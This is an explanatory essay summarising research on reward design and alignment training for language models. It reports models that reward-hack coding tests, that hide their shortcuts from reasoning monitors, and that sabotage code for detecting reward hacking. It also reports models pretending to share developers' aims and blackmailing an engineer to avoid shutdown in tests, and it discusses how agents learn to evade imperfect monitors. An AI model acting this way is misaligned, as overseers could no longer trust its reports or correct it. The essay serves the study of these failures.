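Asking for advice eventually becomes unreliable too. If the agent can predict how the wording of a question will affect the answer, it can choose its own reward and get people to endorse it. Armstrong would train it on examples of honest and manipulative questions, but expects this training to stop working once the agent is powerful enough. The agent would then have to extend its values by its own judgement, with some added caution. This is safe only if it has already learned sound values, and the essay offers no test of whether it has.

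### The cost of caution over many features

An agent that holds a probability distribution over possible rewards, as in inverse reward design, also has caution and questions as its main options. Both become harder to use as the number of features grows. Suppose an agent has 10,000 features, and each weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the others. An action would earn a known reward of 5 and raise every feature by 0.01.

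If every weight is −1, the side effects total −10,000 × 0.01 = −100. But most of the effects usually cancel out, and the standard deviation of their total is only √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The chance that they outweigh the gain of 5 is about three in ten million.

A worst-case planner rejects this action, along with almost any other that has many small effects. A planner that uses the average weights ignores the side effects, because each weight averages 0, and correctly takes the action. But it would just as readily take an action that gained 5 in reward and raised a single feature by 100, which has an even chance of reducing the reward by 100.

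Subtracting twice the standard deviation from the average distinguishes the two actions. The first is then worth 5 − 2 = 3, and the second 5 − 200 = −195. This rule depends on how the weights are related, however. If any two weights have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the first action's side effects is 1 + 9,999ρ:

| Correlation between weights | Standard deviation | Average minus two standard deviations |
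|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −15 |
| 1 | 100 | −195 |

A correlation of only 0.01 is enough to reverse the decision. Some correlation is likely, because many features of a forest or a household matter for the same reasons. The averaging planner would act in all three cases.

When the weights are independent, the sampling planner from inverse reward design would usually still act, because the worst total in 20 samples is a loss of about 1.9 on average. But if one feature has a 1% chance of being disastrous, it has an 82% chance of looking harmless in all 20 samples.

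Asking about individual features is also inefficient when the weights are independent, because the agent would have to learn 7,500 of the 10,000 weights to halve the standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.01, about 300 answers would halve it, because each answer also reveals something about the other weights. If all the weights were the same, one answer would be enough. Questions therefore help most when the danger is greatest, provided the agent knows that the weights are related. The agent could also ask whether the whole action is acceptable, but to answer, the person would have to foresee 10,000 small effects.

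A stronger prior can settle the choice without the agent asking questions. If the agent were certain that only ten features mattered, the largest possible loss would fall from 100 to 0.1. If one feature's weight could be as low as −10,000, that feature alone could cause a loss of 100. The agent cannot use training data to choose between these priors if the relevant features never varied in it. It might get some evidence from the state people have left the world in, as the grid agent did when most of its policies led to the same outcome. It could then expect large departures from that state to be bad on average.

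### Distributions of scores for language models

Developers usually train a language model's reward on comparisons between answers, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the comparisons depend on something the reward model cannot observe, such as who made them.

In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are from high-income families. Suppose information about a grant for low-income students is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the reward model learns to score such answers higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to another answer, which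 is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

Their alternative gives each answer a distribution of scores. A wide distribution suggests that people judged the answer by different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which standard applied. They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

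| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using the lowest 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Single score, trained only on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |

Using the average of the distribution was worse than using a single score, while using its low end roughly halved the failures. Being cautious had little downside because the distribution covered one overall score instead of thousands of separate weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models but did not train a chatbot on them, so a model trained this way might still produce harmful answers that get high scores. The distribution measures disagreement between judgements. If every rater missed the security flaw in a program, the distribution would be narrow, and using its low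 end would barely reduce the program's score.

### Rubrics that judge more than coverage

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Their best method outperformed training on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10 by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so the larger gain comes from a test that resembles the training reward.

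Criteria that fit the question worked better than a fixed list of general ones. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, models trained on AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubric writer saw reference answers and 32.0% when it did not. Rubrics written by people led to a score of 34.8%. In another test, removing the pitfalls from the rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to foresee a model's most common or serious mistakes.

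In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the rubrics gave little weight to avoiding mistakes. Three strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, respond by scoring everything the answer contains, including material the rubric does not mention. They split the answer into sentences and count those that are both factually correct and necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit, shared equally among the sentences that address it, and a sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold. Precision P is the share of sentences that pass both tests, and coverage C is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The basic form of the reward is

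2PC / (P + C).

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, four of which pass, and meets 80% of the criteria. Its reward is 0.53. If the model adds ten more sentences, only one of which passes, and the answer then meets 90% of the criteria, the reward falls to 0.39. Under an ordinary rubric, the reward would have risen from 0.8 to 0.9.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same model with several rewards, and had GPT-5.4 compare its medical answers with those from before training:

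| Training reward | Criteria met | Precision | Preferred to the original | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 times |
| Rubric plus two general criteria, for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 times |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 times |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 times |

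Adding criteria helped very little. Even a method that wrote new criteria throughout training, by comparing the model's current answers with the original model's, reached only 10.6%. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead drops random criteria at each training step so that the model never optimises the same rubric twice. This makes a fixed list harder to exploit, but it cannot add a criterion that the full list lacks.

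Using the judge's overall preference as the reward, without scoring each feature separately, did nearly as well as the new reward, although the resulting answers met fewer of the criteria. These win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant that generated its precision criteria before training won 20.7% of comparisons under the main instructions and 88.6% under another set. The new reward did well under both, winning 68.0% and 84.8%.

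Ryu and colleagues penalize any sentence that earns too little credit, so they don't have to list every possible fault. This amounts to a prior that unrequested material is unwanted. It suits a model that pads its answers, but it has the same drawback as the cautious robot that avoids gold. If the rubric's writer forgot to ask for a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, a sentence giving it would earn no credit, and training would discourage the model from including it.

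## What rewards and written explanations taught language models

Training can also discourage a language model from writing useful information in the reasoning that often precedes its answer. Developers read this reasoning to learn how the model reached its answer and whether it cheated. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

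### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that did not feed into any model Google released. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that usually accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

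Google wanted fewer shortcuts, but penalizing them also discouraged the model from mentioning them in its reasoning. Suppose a model can solve a coding task properly half the time, while a shortcut always passes the tests. Passing earns a reward of 1, and a grader subtracts 1 whenever it detects a shortcut. The grader detects 90% of the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, but only 20% when it must rely on the answer alone.

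| Behaviour | Average reward if the grader reads the reasoning | Average reward if the grader reads only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the task properly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the shortcut and mention it | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Take the shortcut silently | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the model always wrote down its plans, a grader that read the reasoning would make proper work earn the most reward, as the designer intended. But a model that can leave out its plan earns the most by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If the grader reads only the answer, the shortcut still earns a high reward, but training doesn't discourage the model from mentioning it, so developers can find it by reading the reasoning.

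In a comparable run at Google, the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase, because a reward for passing tests can encourage shortcuts without any penalty on the reasoning.

The percentages also measure different things. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the features that accompany them did, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall in wording would then have come from the model writing less about each shortcut it mentioned.

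Earlier training, rather than the penalty, may have taught the model to take a shortcut without writing about it. This ability varies between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the same penalty might have had less effect on another company's model. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a penalty of this kind could hide more in newer models.

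*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the general case of an agent rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule yields a higher average reward even after the penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what the designer wanted. In the coding example, a penalty of 3 would reduce the average reward for a silent shortcut to 0.4, less than the reward for proper work. But if the model then learned to hide its shortcuts better, so that the grader noticed only 10% of them, the average would rise to 0.7. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe.

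The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models seem far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). How reassuring this is depends on how well the tests detect shortcuts a model doesn't mention. Google cited its accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### How cheating on code spread

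A reward can also affect behaviour that it never scores. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model that had only been pretrained about ways to cheat on programming tasks, using either invented documents or the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating was possible, chosen from those Anthropic had used to train its products. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that means success, so that the tests appeared to pass.

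The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as cooperating with malicious people and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

The reward depended only on whether programs passed their tests. It never varied with whether the model sabotaged a colleague's work, just as the development yard in the parcel example never varied with the value of red terrain. The reward therefore could not have conveyed how the model should behave when sabotage was possible. The model's behaviour there depended on how it generalised from cheating, which depended on what it had learned before.

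MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried ordinary safety training, in which the model earned rewards for good behaviour in conversations. The model behaved well in similar conversations afterwards but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did using a wider variety of situations in the safety training.

The remedy most informative about what a reward conveys was one the researchers call inoculation prompting. They left the reward unchanged and added a line to the system prompt, the instructions that precede a task, telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Since the reward and the cheating were nearly the same with and without the added line, the difference must have come from the prompt.

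The setting was artificial because the researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks on which the tricks worked. How far misbehaviour spreads also depends on the model and the training method. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with publicly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to cheat. Some then misbehaved severely in some tests, but the researchers did not find high rates of misbehaviour across all the tests.

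Golechha and colleagues also found an unexpected effect of the KL penalty, which developers use to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. Models trained with the penalty learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A possible explanation is that the penalty applies to every word a model writes. Reasoning about honest work resembles the earlier model's reasoning, so it incurs little penalty, while the few lines of code that do the cheating earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty on them. As in Google's accident, pressure on the text made it less informative about the behaviour. Broader misbehaviour was more common without the penalty.

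### Why a prompt can change the lesson

One way to understand inoculation prompting is to treat each rewarded answer as evidence about the kind of character the model should play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

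Suppose there are only two characters. The first follows instructions, so it takes a shortcut 1% of the time when the prompt implies that shortcuts are wrong, and 50% of the time when the prompt allows them. The second cheats 50% of the time whatever the prompt contains. The model starts with a probability of 1% on the second character, and training updates this by Bayes' rule after every rewarded shortcut:

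| Rewarded shortcuts | Probability of the cheating character, shortcuts implied to be wrong | Probability of the cheating character, shortcuts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 1% |
| 2 | 96% | 1% |

Under the first prompt, the cheating character is 50 times as likely as the other to take a shortcut. Under the second, both characters are equally likely to take it, so a shortcut is no evidence of which one the model is playing. The table only illustrates how the same reward can convey different information in a different context, since real training adjusts billions of numbers and does not apply Bayes' rule to two characters.

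It also shows how a narrow signal could have a broad effect. A few bits may be enough to choose a character, and that character determines how the model behaves in many situations. The details of that behavior come from the text the model learned from earlier.

Researchers at OpenAI have found some evidence for this inside models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Patterns of internal activity that the researchers associate with misaligned characters were more active in these models. Misbehaviour increased when they strengthened one of these patterns and decreased when they suppressed it. A little further training, even on unrelated material, could reverse the misalignment. This is easier to explain if narrow training mostly selects among characters the model already has than if it builds a new one.

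Inoculation prompting leaves the reward unchanged, so training still reinforces cheating. A designer who uses this method accepts that the model will learn to cheat and tries to limit what else it learns from doing so. The designer must know that cheating is possible before mentioning it in the prompt, although one general sentence may cover tricks nobody has thought of.

### Refusals, advice and stories

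If context can change what a model learns from a reward, designers may be able to supply useful context deliberately. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic. Their tests gave the model a fictional job and a chance to pursue its goal unethically. In one test, the model had access to a company's email and learned that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

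Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, because it is quicker to test than reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts with suitable rewards. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

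| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Model declines to misbehave in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Model also reasons about its values in those cases | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of the previous kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In every example in the second row, the model turned down an opportunity very like the ones in the tests, but training on these examples had surprisingly little effect. An example of good behaviour fits many rules. A model that ignores the engineer's affair might respect privacy, might have found a better way to reach its goal, or might not have noticed the opportunity. The researchers produced the better examples in the next row by giving the model extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules when it wrote its responses, then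 removing the instructions before training. The resulting responses were more likely to explain why the model would not misbehave.

This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the reasons, since the model avoided the unethical act in both sets. But the extra instructions also changed what it did instead. For example, it was more likely to say openly that it thought a decision was unfair, so some of the improvement may have come from better actions.

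The examples of advice differed much more from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. These examples reduced misbehaviour as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The reduction depended on the quality of the advice. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

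The difference between the methods was clearest in Anthropic's automated audits, which look for a much wider range of misbehaviour than the tests. Training directly on test-like cases nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the tests but did not reduce it in the audits. Of the models compared, the one trained on advice did best overall. A developer who had trained only on the test-like cases could no longer have relied on the test to reveal the remaining misbehaviour.

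The number of tokens is a poor measure of how much information the designers supplied. Claude wrote the examples, guided by the constitution and some instructions, so much of the text restated what it had already learned or could work out. The experiment shows that the choice of examples matters a lot for a model with this background. It can't show how many bits would convey the same objective to a model never trained on text about honesty or blackmail.

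### Changing what the model already expects

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on patterns it learned in pre-training. A test in which an AI faces shutdown resembles the beginning of a science-fiction story, and in many such stories the AI behaves badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

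They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. These texts resembled ordinary pre-training material and did not show the models how to respond to a user. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, often including a character's thoughts, and none were about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The remaining rate is higher than in the table above, but the starting points and tests were different, so the figures don't fairly compare the methods.

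To test whether the effect would last through later training on a reward, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those were also trained on examples of good answers, either about harmful requests or about the model's own values. All four then received the same kind of reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The documents and good examples improved the results on tests of the constitution and on a shorter version of the automated audits, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

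Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) test the role of earlier documents more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about different statements of how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, so the fine-tuning examples alone could not have determined those values. This parallels the inoculation result, with documents in place of a prompt.

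Kutasov and colleagues found a related effect with prompts. They wrote an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve a goal. This instruction makes a model misbehave more often, but training on examples of very good behaviour reduced later misbehaviour more when the instruction came before the examples. In terms of the two characters, good behaviour is stronger evidence of a good character when the prompt has encouraged bad behaviour.

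A model can learn to describe a character without fully adopting it. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what the model itself believes. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a production model that scored zero on the original tests of misbehaviour. But models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach them to recite it.

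### How far the lessons carry

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey gave a less encouraging account of alignment training at the same company. Lindsey writes that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the most obvious method generalised poorly, and had tested the better methods mainly on small and medium-sized models from 2025.

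They acknowledged that their audits also had limits. Anthropic later investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and reported that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. So a method that also works in separate audits has passed a harder test than one that works only on familiar cases, but the audits cover only some of the situations the model will meet.

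Baum gives a reason to expect narrow learning. A model that can distinguish safety training from the training that rewards it for completing tasks can learn to follow the safety rules during the first and break them during the second. Rewards for good behaviour in conversations fit this conditional policy as well as they fit the general one the designer intended, so only rewards in other situations can distinguish between them.

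Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues supports this explanation. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to conversations in which a user asks for something harmful. The model never needed the tools, and the user's request stayed the same. When training included these conversations, reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour in the agentic tests somewhat faster. The additions contained no new information about which requests were harmful, but they made it harder for the model to learn to apply the rules only in plain conversations.

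Variety does not help when the rewards favour the wrong behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating, and they want developers to find ways to make rewards consistent with the constitution. Anthropic investigated the incidents and found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive models. It tentatively attributes this to changes in both the reinforcement learning tasks and the alignment training, but could not identify a single cause for the incidents.

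To separate such causes, researchers need to measure how each part of training changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo has checked the framework on several models and training methods. By applying a method of this kind to a run like Google's, researchers might learn how much of the increase in silent shortcuts came from the accidental penalty and how much from the reward for passing tests.
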